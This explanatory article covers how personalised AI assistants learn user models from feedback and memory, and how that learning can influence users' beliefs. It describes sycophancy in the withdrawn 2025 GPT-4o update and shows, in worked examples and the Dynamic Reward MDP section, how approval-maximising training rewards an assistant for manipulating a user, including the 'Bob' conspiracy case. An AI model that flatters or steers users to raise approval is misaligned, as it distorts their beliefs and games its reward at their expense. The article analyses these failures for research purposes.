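# How personalised AI assistants influence what their users believe and express

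## What is a personalised AI assistant, and what counts as influence on its user?

A personalised AI assistant is a chatbot or software agent whose answers depend on information about the user, which the user has stated or the system has inferred. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot all have features of this kind. People ask these assistants about politics, money and their marriages, so researchers have begun to ask whether an assistant that adapts to its users also influences what they believe and express.

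Suppose a retired teacher uses one assistant from January to June. She gives a thumbs-up to short answers. When it drafts letters to the town council about a plan to build flats near her home, she deletes any concessions to the developers. When it raises an argument for the flats, she replies that it is missing the point. By June, its drafts no longer include concessions, and its answers about the plan begin with concerns about traffic and shade. She is also more firmly against the flats than she was in January.

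This story contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the assistant changed its answers, which anyone can check by comparing drafts. The second is that the teacher changed her mind, and checking that requires some record of what she thought in January. The third is that personalisation caused the change of mind, which could be false even if the other two claims are true. For example, a public meeting in April may have changed her mind, or an assistant with no information about her might have influenced her just as much.

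The user's ratings, deletions and replies are all *preference feedback*, meaning any signal of what a user likes in an answer. The system's *user model* is whatever representation of the user it keeps, whether as numbers, a written profile or stored memories.

### Training on everyone's feedback

Feedback shaped chatbots long before they could remember individual users. Developers first train a language model on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to turn it into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company begins this further training with examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

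People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers commonly train a second model, the *reward model*, to do it. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use many such choices to train the reward model to predict how much people will like an answer. Training a model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

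A reward model trained on ratings from many people learns what most of them prefer. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the reply that compliments the user's essay, the model scores compliments highly, and an assistant trained with it compliments all users, including those who would agree with the other 30 raters.

In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT‑4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days after release. This is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or praising the user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. OpenAI's early assessment was that the thumbs data probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but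 the update also included several other changes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the mistake to giving short-term feedback too much weight, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

None of this required the model to have any information about the person it was flattering. Users who had never rated a response got the same sycophantic model as everyone else. (OpenAI saw cases where a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly.) With personalisation, the teacher's feedback changes the answers she gets but not the ones her neighbour gets.

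### Where a system can keep what it learns about one person

There are three places to put the adaptation, and they differ in cost and in how easily anyone can inspect or remove it.

The first is the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Retraining all of them for every customer would be far too expensive, so researchers instead add a small set of extra numbers for each person, most often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), while everyone shares the underlying model. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) points out that training on one person's narrow body of text can damage the model's general abilities, including its ability to follow instructions. In a newer variant, a second network produces each person's extra numbers, which removes the need for a separate training job per user. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*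 (2026) compares this variant with ordinary LoRA.

A *per-user reward model* predicts which answers one person will like, without changing the language model itself. The system can write several candidate answers and send the one with the highest predicted score. The prediction is often based on a list of numbers that represents the user. In the schemes that *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) surveys, people with similar preferences get similar numbers. The next section explains the mathematics.

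The third place is the text in front of the question. A language model responds to all the text it receives, so the system can personalise its answers by adding notes about the user before the user's own words. Removing the notes removes the personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at Google DeepMind, illustrates the two main ways of adding such notes. For *profile-based* personalisation, participants filled in a long survey, and a Gemini model rewrote the results as a description of the person. A score on a psychological scale called "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges", and a four out of five became "often stays on task". For *memory-based* personalisation, the researchers summarised each participant's earlier conversations every night and placed the summary in the next day's instructions.

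An assistant can also store preferences it learns from ratings and edits. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, a research agent asks the user when it lacks a preference it needs, acts on the preferences it has stored, and updates them when the user corrects it. So an assistant that responds to feedback has not necessarily been retrained.

### What the products do

*From Retrieval to Weights* observes that adapting a model to one person has mostly meant changing its input, and the companies' descriptions of their products fit that.

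OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's written instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources ChatGPT may draw on when it answers. Over time, its memory has come to depend less on users asking it to remember things. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version saved notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In 2025 the company added a background process that automatically creates memories from many chats, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a more capable version. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but OpenAI warns that the summary is incomplete and that the sources listed under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it.

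ChatGPT also has a daily briefing, Pulse, in which a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings help to select that user's later topics. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* does not explain how the ratings are used. A separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether a person's chats may help train the shared model. If memory and this setting are both on, one conversation can add to the assistant's notes about that user and also help train the next model that everybody uses. Anyone trying to work out why their assistant changed has to consider both possibilities.

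Gemini's personalisation draws on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube as well as past chats, and Google's *Personal Intelligence* presents it as optional. A person's mail and photographs can be orders of magnitude more than the model can read at once, so the system searches for relevant pieces and adds them to the text the model reads (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). Google trains on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to answer the prompts, but not directly on the inbox or photo library.

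Claude saves notes under separate topics as the user chats, and this is on by default for individual subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the notes exclude politics, religion, health and similar subjects unless the user opts in. Without that opt-in, Claude can't use saved notes about a user's politics to tailor its political answers, though it could still use what she says about her politics in the current conversation. Microsoft's Copilot saves the preferences users state and merges related ones. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises an agent that learns from conversations and gets "sharper along the way", but doesn't specify what changes inside it. None of these companies describes fitting separate weights or a separate reward model to each customer.

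*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers, who had requested their data under European data-protection law. Only 4 per cent of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something. About half held psychological content, such as a user's fear of failing at major career decisions. The researchers detected requests by searching for words like "remember" and "store", so they would have missed requests phrased differently. Their psychological categories also include plain preferences and plans, so the content may be less intimate than "half" suggests. Both figures describe ChatGPT's older system of saved memories. Still, it is hard to dispute that ChatGPT, rather than the user, initiated nearly all the memories in this sample.

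### The case for personalisation

The simplest argument for personalisation is that generic answers are often bad. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. Without memory, the model gives a long checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With the user's camera, housing and two flash units in memory, it recommends a part for each flash and adds that a single part probably won't work for both. OpenAI chose the example, but the problem will be familiar to anyone who has had to tell a chatbot about the same allergy repeatedly.

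For some people, personalisation is more than a convenience. Akbulut and colleagues list education and accessibility among the reasons for building personalised assistants. A student who needs worked examples, or a reader with dyslexia who needs short sentences, has to say so only once.

The most serious argument for personalisation is that people have different values. A single shared assistant always overrules the 30 raters out of 100 who did not want compliments, and it does the same to people whose religion, politics or idea of good manners is in the minority. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* states the remedy in its title. OpenAI makes a political version of the argument in *The power of personalized AI*, comparing an assistant that people can customise with a democracy that honours differences of opinion.

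The argument is strong for matters that depend on the person's values. For example, a vegetarian should get vegetarian menus. But the argument doesn't justify telling a vegetarian that meat is more dangerous than the evidence indicates, and an assistant that has learned which kinds of answers a user likes may not have learned to tell these cases apart. Even harmless failures show how an assistant can apply a true fact about someone to questions where it isn't relevant. In what Venkatachary calls "tunnel vision", the system learns that a user likes coffee shops and, when she asks for a trip to Australia, plans a tour of coffee shops.

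### Influence on beliefs, preferences and expression

An assistant influences a person when she would have believed, wanted or expressed something different without it.

An assistant influences a user's *beliefs* when it changes what the user takes to be true. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which AI dialogues tailored to the participant reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted two months. A change in belief is called *belief revision* when evidence causes it and *belief drift* when repeated nudging does.

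Influence on *preferences* concerns what someone wants. Suppose a reader who loves long novels once says she is busy, so her assistant recommends short ones for a year, and she now finds long novels tiresome. If that would not have happened without the assistant, it is an *induced preference shift*. But she may just have discovered some good short novels, and the two cases look much alike from outside.

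Influence on *expression* affects what someone says or writes, and it can happen without changing what they believe. The teacher may still think the developers have a point about the housing shortage. But her assistant's draft left that point out and she was in a hurry, so she sent the council a more one-sided letter than she would have written herself.

Influencing a user is not harmful in itself. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking changes what the patient believes, wants and tells his friends, and we consider that good medicine. Some criterion other than change has to separate good influence from bad, and there are three usual candidates.

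One consideration is whether evidence changed the user's view. Checking that each sentence is true is not enough to establish this. If the teacher's assistant gives her only true facts about traffic and shade, she can still end up with a view she would not hold if she had seen the facts it omitted.

Another is awareness, since influence seems more acceptable when the person can see it happening. But noticing influence may not prevent it. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and rank them again. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their demographic details and values. In that group, 59 per cent reconsidered their ranking, against 35 per cent of the rest, and the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled. They noticed the personalisation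 and reported feeling more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy.

The researchers fixed the AI's ranking of the stocks in advance, whatever the participant had first chosen, and kept the underlying evidence the same with and without tailoring. The extra shift towards that ranking with tailoring therefore came from framing, and can't generally be explained by the AI helping people see which stocks suited their own priorities. So awareness alone is weak protection, at least for choices like this one, where several answers are defensible and the participants had no strong reason to resist.

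The last candidate is later endorsement, meaning that the person, looking back and knowing how the change came about, would be glad of it. Approval at the time is not a substitute. The users who tried the sycophantic GPT‑4o before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it partly for that reason. Waiting helps, but the influence may have altered the standards by which the person judges it. In June the teacher might well approve of how her views have hardened, because by then she holds them. It would be more informative to ask her in January what sort of argument ought to change her mind about the flats, and then compare her answer with what the assistant went on to show her.

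## How does an assistant learn a model of one person from feedback?

User models can be numerical or written, because a choice between two answers is easy to turn into numbers, while an edit or a reply is easier to turn into a sentence about the user. Numerical models are the better place to start because the arithmetic shows how little a few choices can reveal about someone.

### From choices to numbers

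Most reward models, whether for one person or for everyone, use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer $y$ to a question $x$ gets a score, $r(x,y)$. The gap between two scores then gives the probability that someone prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 if the two scores are equal, 0.73 if $A$ scores 1 higher, and 0.95 if $A$ scores 3 higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

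In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) give the example of one user who prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. Any difference in reward that makes one user's choice more probable makes the other's less probable, so a reward model shared by both does best by scoring the two answers equally. It then predicts that each user is equally likely to choose either answer, although neither is indifferent.

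Lopsided splits have the same problem. Of the 100 raters in the previous section, 70 preferred a reply with a compliment. The best-fitting gap is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85, so the model predicts a 70 per cent chance that any given person will prefer the compliment. This describes the crowd well, but if every rater's taste is firm, the right figure is 100 per cent for 70 of them and zero for the other 30. More ratings from the same crowd will not bring the prediction closer to either figure.

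The usual remedy is to let the score depend on the user, $u$, by making it a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,\phi_K(x,y)$$

Each $\phi$ measures some quality of an answer, such as its formality or its brevity, and is the same for everybody. The weights $w_u$ belong to one person, and together they form that person's *user vector*. Putting $r_u$ in place of $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula gives a separate prediction for each user, so a lover of formal answers and a lover of casual ones no longer cancel out. (A neural network usually learns the $\phi$ functions from everyone's choices, so they need not match any quality that has a name. "Formality" is a label for the reader's convenience.)

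### Two choices, worked through

Suppose the retired teacher's assistant scores answers on just two qualities, warmth and agreement with her, and both weights start at 0. She sees two answers about the flats and picks the one that scores 1 point higher on both qualities. Later she makes another choice between answers with the same differences.

After each choice, the system calculates the shortfall, which is 1 minus the probability it had predicted for the answer she chose. It then adds to each weight the step size times the shortfall times the difference between the two answers on that quality. Here the step size and both differences are 1. Both weights start at 0, so the model gives her first choice a probability of 0.5. The shortfall is 0.5, and both weights rise to 0.5. For her second choice, the answer she picks scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 higher than the other, which gives it a probability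 of 0.73. The shortfall is now 0.27, and both weights rise to about 0.77.

| Choice | Picked answer relative to the other | Predicted probability of her choice | Weight on warmth afterwards | Weight on agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warmth +1, agreement +1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | warmth +1, agreement +1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 3 (if it happens) | warmth +1, agreement −1 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.27 |

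She may have wanted only the warmth, perhaps because the colder answers sounded like a planning officer. But each answer she chose was higher in warmth and agreement by the same amount, so the model gives both equal weight. If two answers are equally warm but one scores 1 higher on agreement, the model predicts a 68 per cent chance that she will pick that one, although she has never made a choice of that kind.

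Ten more choices like the first two would raise the weights on warmth and agreement together, without showing which one she prefers. A single choice between a warm answer that disagrees with her and a cold one that agrees would help far more to distinguish them, as the last row of the table shows, but she has to be shown both answers. An assistant that writes several candidates and sends only the one with the highest score will rarely send her a warm answer that disagrees, because it has already raised the weight on agreement.

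### Borrowing from other users

Real systems have to weigh more than two qualities but don't have many more choices to learn from. Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per user in PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the answers. That is too few to estimate a dozen weights reliably, so practical methods fill the gaps with patterns from other people.

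Lee and colleagues represent a user's taste as a probability distribution instead of a single point. A network converts each of the user's choices into a Gaussian distribution whose centre estimates the person's taste and whose spread measures the uncertainty of that estimate. Multiplying these distributions together gives one distribution for the user, in which clearer choices count for more and which narrows as choices accumulate. The system then compares it with a set of shared distributions that represent common styles of preference. The closer the user's distribution is to a style's, in both centre and spread, the more weight that style gets in the user's reward.

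The method also hedges its predictions. Let $\mu$ be the weighted average gap between two answers across the user's styles, and $s^2$ the variance of that gap from style to style. The predicted probability becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

If all the user's styles favour the same answer by the same margin, $s^2$ is 0 and this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. If the styles conflict, the prediction moves towards 0.5. With an average gap of 1 and a variance of 4, for example, it drops from 0.73 to 0.65. The system therefore represents, to some extent, how little evidence it has about the user. In one of the paper's case studies, the cloud is tight for a user with 19 consistent choices and wide for a user with three equally consistent ones.

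*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling, a method for finding good initial weights. For each user, it starts from the same weights and takes one update step using a tenth of that user's choices, much as in the table above. It then tests the updated weights on the other nine tenths, and adjusts the shared initial weights (and the $\phi$ functions) so that a single update step predicts choices better. It repeats this over many users, with extra emphasis on those whose choices it still predicts badly. For a new user, the method starts from the resulting weights and needs only a few choices to adapt them.

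Under such a scheme, if most earlier users preferred answers that agreed with them, the teacher's weight on agreement would be above zero before she had chosen anything. Her user vector would partly describe other people's preferences, and with only five or six choices of her own to offset theirs, it might continue to do so for some time.

Both methods beat a shared reward model at predicting which of two answers a user preferred, where guessing would be right half the time, but the margins are small on real people's choices. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues' shared model was right 60.1 per cent of the time and their personalised one 61.8 per cent. Cai and colleagues, using a stronger underlying model, improved from 64.4 to 65.3 per cent. They gained slightly more, from 67.8 to 69.6 per cent, on a set of Reddit summaries for which each training user supplied 100 comparisons. Lee and colleagues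 got a larger improvement, from 90.4 to 95.3 per cent, on simulated users whom the benchmark's designers had made to differ sharply. Personalising can also make predictions worse. On those simulated users, one older method was right 94.4 per cent of the time for users whose choices it had trained on but only 81.1 per cent for new users, well below the shared model.

Accuracy was far below average for some users. For the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, Meta Reward Modeling was right only about 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Part of this is bad luck, because with so few test choices per person, the model was bound to do badly on somebody. Still, removing the extra emphasis on difficult users hardly changed the figure, which suggests that the preferences of people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalisation, remain hard to learn.

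Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, calls the empirical case for personalised reward models mixed, and cites work in which shared models matched or beat them. Kang then proves a theorem about when user-specific data helps, assuming that rewards are weighted sums of shared features and that each user has a clear favourite among the possible answers. Under those assumptions, a simple learner makes only a limited total amount of error, however long it runs, if the users' weights together cover every direction of taste that could change which answer is best. Otherwise, every learner in a broad class keeps accumulating errors. For example, if everyone in the training population values warmth and agreement in the same proportion, a system can't learn from their choices how to separate the two for a newcomer who weighs them differently.

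### Turning edits into a description

Edits carry more information than choices. When the teacher deletes a sentence, she shows which sentence she objected to but not why, so a system has to supply a reason itself to use the edit next time.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) sets up the problem in a framework called PRELUDE. In each round, the user supplies some material, the assistant writes a draft, and the user edits it according to a preference the assistant cannot see. PRELUDE scores each round by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the user inserted, deleted or replaced, and the assistant aims to keep the total low over many rounds.

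Their algorithm, CIPHER, leaves the language model's weights alone and keeps a growing list of written descriptions of what the user likes. A round goes like this:

1. The system finds the past tasks most similar to the new one, up to five in the experiments, and retrieves the descriptions it saved with them.
2. The language model merges those descriptions into one.
3. The merged description goes into the instructions for the new draft, in words such as "This user has a preference of …".
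4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edits are substantial, the language model writes a new description that best explains them. If there are few or none, the system keeps the description it used.
6. The system saves the result with the current task, ready for the next search.

Gao and colleagues tested this over 200 rounds with GPT‑4 playing the user. They gave the simulated user a different preferred style for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia articles and playful storytelling for news. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced the user's total editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails.

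The assistant needed to match each preference to the right task. Two simpler methods learned a single description of the user and applied it to everything. On summaries, they led to 20 and 35 per cent more editing than learning nothing, presumably because summarising film reviews for children, when the user wanted that only for news, is worse than using no particular style. A user model can therefore be accurate for some tasks and still make the assistant worse at others.

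The warmth-and-agreement problem returns at the fifth step, this time in the written description of the teacher's preferences. Suppose the teacher deletes a paragraph conceding that the town needs housing. "Prefers short letters" would explain that edit, but so would "prefers letters without concessions" or "thinks the housing figures are out of date". The language model records the explanation it picks as best and uses it to write the next draft. This step also treats a lack of edits as success. If the teacher is in a hurry and sends a draft unchanged, the system records the description used for that draft as one that worked.

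One advantage of descriptions over user vectors is that users can read and correct them. A user who saw a weight of 0.77 on the fourth $\phi$ function couldn't tell whether it described them fairly.

### Learning from a person's own writing

An edited draft is partly the assistant's work, so a system that learns about a user from edited drafts is learning partly from its own writing. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) make this objection to PRELUDE in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, noting that the editing process "unduly influences the user's writing". They also found only a weak correlation, about −0.4, between how accurate the inferred preferences were and how much editing the drafts needed. Some of the hidden preferences, such as "clear", described how the model would have written anyway. Less editing is therefore poor evidence that the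 assistant has learned what the user prefers.

Their alternative, PROSE, learns from texts the user wrote without the assistant's help. The assistant attempts the same task, and the language model compares its attempt with the user's version and revises its description of the user to explain the differences. The assistant then tries again with the new description, for up to five rounds. Next, the system breaks the description into parts, such as "uses emojis", and drops any part that the user's earlier samples don't support. This check guards against mistaking a feature of one text for a lasting trait, though it improved the results only slightly in the experiments.

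Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues scored each method on a scale from 0, for an assistant with no information about the user, to 100, for one that had the user's true preferences. Across four language models, CIPHER scored about 40 and PROSE about 73. Pasting the user's earlier texts into the prompt without a description scored about 84. Using both the texts and a description scored highest, at about 88.

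PROSE's descriptions matched the true preferences poorly. A language model rated the match, giving the descriptions 1.49 and the true preferences themselves 3.87. A readable profile can thus miss most of what matters about a person's style while the drafts still improve. A user who reads the profile and finds nothing wrong with it has not seen everything that shapes the drafts, particularly if her old letters are also in the prompt.

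Both papers rely mainly on simulated users. Gao and colleagues also asked seven people to compare outputs, and they preferred CIPHER to its best rival 73 per cent of the time. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked 16 people, who preferred PROSE combined with samples to CIPHER 92 per cent of the time. But both groups were judging texts written to preferences that the researchers had invented, so neither result measures how well these methods capture what a real person wants from her own letters.

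### Learning from critiques and replies

Users rarely rate answers, but they reply to almost all of them, and a reply such as "you're missing the point" is also feedback. Shen, Xia and colleagues (October 2026) train on this kind of feedback in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*. In their system, a *persona* is a manner of helping, such as warm or concise, rather than a description of the user. Each persona is a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) added to a language model that stays fixed.

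To train the concise persona, the system has a second model criticise the persona's answer to a request, stating what to change and what to keep. In a separate tutoring experiment, the feedback is a simulated student's reply to the tutor rather than a critique from a second model. The student has a hidden preference for either explanations or questions.

A *gate* then controls whether the exchange is used for training. If the critic or the student accepts the answer, or the critic's feedback contains nothing usable, the gate stays shut and the weights do not change. If the answer needs correcting, the gate opens. The fixed model then receives the persona's description and the feedback, and calculates which word it would now predict at each point in the answer. Training shifts the persona's weights towards those predictions, which turns a general complaint into many small corrections, each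 tied to a particular word.

The gate seems to matter. On single requests, personas trained with it won 61 per cent of comparisons against personas trained on every response, with a language model as judge. In tutoring, it helped the question-asking persona (55 per cent) but made little difference to the explaining one. With the gate, an accepted answer changes nothing, whereas CIPHER saves an unedited draft as a confirmation.

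After training, a small classifier called a router reads the current request or conversation and picks a persona, or a blend of two. On single requests, this system won 62 per cent of comparisons against one that used the same router but put written persona descriptions in the prompt. All users share the same four personas for single requests and the same two for tutoring, and the system chooses between them using only the current request or conversation. This limits how closely it can fit any one user, but it also means the system keeps no permanent record of a user that could become inaccurate.

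### What ChatGPT wrote down

All the methods so far are research prototypes. The best evidence from a product with hundreds of millions of users still comes from Dash and colleagues, who collected 2,050 saved ChatGPT memories from 80 volunteers. About half of the memories were psychological.

The exported histories record each time ChatGPT called the internal tool that saves memories, so the researchers could trace every memory to the message that triggered it. The memories came from 65 of the 80 people, in conversations totalling 22,971 exchanges. About one in eleven of those exchanges led ChatGPT to save a memory.

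GPT‑4o sorted the memories into categories, and two of the researchers checked a sample by hand. They agreed with it 93 per cent of the time on psychological content, but only 74 per cent of the time on personal data as European law defines it. GPT‑4o's finding that 28 per cent of memories contained such personal data is therefore less reliable. Of the psychological memories, 73 per cent recorded desires and 11 per cent recorded beliefs, so beliefs appeared in about 6 per cent of all memories. If ChatGPT used these memories to tailor what it said about politics or medicine, it would mostly have relied on what people wanted rather than what they thought was true.

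The paper also reports that 84 per cent of the memories are grounded in what the user said. This figure is actually the average share of the words in a memory that also appear in the user's history, which includes memories ChatGPT had saved earlier. The overlap is 63 per cent with only the user's own messages in the same conversation, and 47 per cent with the single message that triggered the memory. The researchers suggest that old memories may be influencing new ones. They may be right, but a longer text will contain more of any memory's words whether or not it influenced the memory.

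In a separate check that gives a better idea of accuracy, GPT‑4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories probably came from uploaded files that GPT‑4o could not see. By this measure, ChatGPT's memories were fairly faithful to the conversations.

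A saved memory can accurately reflect what a user asked for and still describe the user poorly. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but he might have been making a playlist for his nephew. Another asked for cheap meals that would give more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he wants to improve his energy by adjusting his diet. In both cases, ChatGPT turned a single request into a lasting fact about the person, without information about why he made it. The study covers a small group of regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

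### When the user changes

Even a perfect description of a person goes out of date when their preferences change. Shen and colleagues tested an easy version of this problem, in which simulated students switched without warning from wanting explanations to wanting questions, or the reverse. The router wasn't trained on such switches, but it recovered after the student's first complaint, and over whole lessons the students were satisfied with 76.7 per cent of the tutor's turns. The figure was 79.2 per cent for a version that was given the switch in advance.

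Those students complained out loud, but people often do not. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe a user who says she likes savoury food, later mentions that she has been exploring local bakeries, and later still says she has come to enjoy something sweet. She never announces a change, but her preference goes from *established* after the first remark to *uncertain* after the second and *revised* after the third.

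The researchers, most of them at Meta, used 500 dialogues in five languages to ask people what an assistant should do in each state. They then had eight language models write replies to 25,006 turns of simulated conversation.

| State of the preference | People's choices for a reply that simply acts on the old preference | Models' replies that mainly did so |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90% | 83% |
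| Uncertain | 9% | 59% |
| Revised | 6% | 52% |

When the preference was uncertain, people voted in almost equal numbers for replies that asked for more information, checked whether the old preference still held, or offered options. The eight models did these things more often as the evidence weakened, but only 37 per cent of their replies took a suitable approach to an uncertain preference, and 48 per cent to a revised one. GPT‑5.4 did best, with 62 and 68 per cent respectively. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

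The models failed to choose the right approach unprompted, though they carried it out in 95 per cent of cases when told what it was. They could usually recognise a good reply, picking a suitable one from a list of four more than 80 per cent of the time in every state (guessing would have scored 50). Memory was not the problem either, since giving them a full and correct record of the user's preferences made almost no difference. Examples and explicit instructions made the models more cautious in general, so they also began to hedge about preferences that were settled.

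Dey and colleagues could identify the state of the preference from the internal activity of four of the smaller models about 80 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. They found little sign that this information affected the choice of reply. Training that rewarded the models for connecting this information to their replies raised the share of suitable replies from 48 to about 66 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the best ordinary training. The tendency to act on old preferences is therefore at least partly a result of how developers train these models, and different training can reduce it.

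The users in this benchmark were simulated, though human annotators checked a sample of the dialogues and picked a suitable reply 92 per cent of the time. The conversations always contain evidence when a user's preferences change, but a real person who loses a job or receives a diagnosis may want quite different things the next day and mention none of it to an assistant.

A stale user model matters because an assistant can also influence people by keeping their views from changing. Suppose the public meeting in April had softened the teacher's opposition to the flats. If the assistant still drafted her letters to suit her January opinions, it would give her a fluent version of the case she was beginning to doubt every week. If she then kept opposing the flats, comparing her views in January and June would show no change, and so no sign of the assistant's influence.

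## Does learning from approval reward an assistant for changing its user?

Learning from approval can reward an assistant for changing its user. The assistant scores higher when its answers suit the user better, but also when the user becomes easier to suit. If training credits the assistant with approval from a user it has changed, then changing users is one way to score well, and the training has an *influence incentive*. The theory behind this is fairly solid, but the experiments are narrower and mostly show models learning to exploit weaknesses that users already have.

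### Five answers about the flats

Suppose the retired teacher asks her assistant five questions about the flats and scores each answer. In January she likes balanced answers and gives them 1 point each. The assistant could instead start with an answer that ridicules everyone who supports the flats. She dislikes that answer and gives it −1, but it turns her against the developers, and she then gives one-sided answers 2 points each. By her January standard, those one-sided answers would have been worth 0.

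| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Push, then one-sided answers, as she scores them at the time | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| The same answers by her January standard | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Training that maximises the total of her scores favours the push, because 7 is more than 5. By her January standard, she would have done better with no assistant.

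The result depends on the *horizon*, which is the number of turns over which training adds up the reward. Over $H$ turns, balanced answers earn $H$ points and pushing earns $2H-3$. The two tie at three turns, and pushing wins from the fourth. More generally, if balanced answers earn $b$ each, the push earns $p$, and one-sided answers earn a larger amount $g$ afterwards, pushing pays when

$$H > \frac{g-p}{g-b}$$

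With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 3. It would rise to 21 if the push made her only slightly easier to please, so that one-sided answers earned 1.1 instead of 2. Even a small change in the user can make up for the approval lost by the push, provided training counts approval far enough into the future.

### Dynamic Reward MDPs

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes, so an MDP cannot represent the teacher's change of mind.

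Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person to the model. Their *Dynamic Reward MDP* has five parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the situations and actions, as before. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects how the person judges things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together, so an action can change either. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$.

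This is why the same answer can score 0 in January and 2 in June, when a different $R_\theta$ scores it. Adding the teacher's cognitive state to the description of the situation would let a system predict which score she will give, but it would not determine which score should count.

In the paper's own example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. His original self scores the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. Suppose training maximises *real-time reward*, in which the person scores each step as he is at that step:

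$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

When outcomes are uncertain, training maximises the average of this total. For any horizon longer than two steps, the system's best *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, is to convert Bob and keep showing him conspiracy content. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

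Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have without the system. By this definition, a good maths tutor's objective also creates an influence incentive, so the term does not imply harm.

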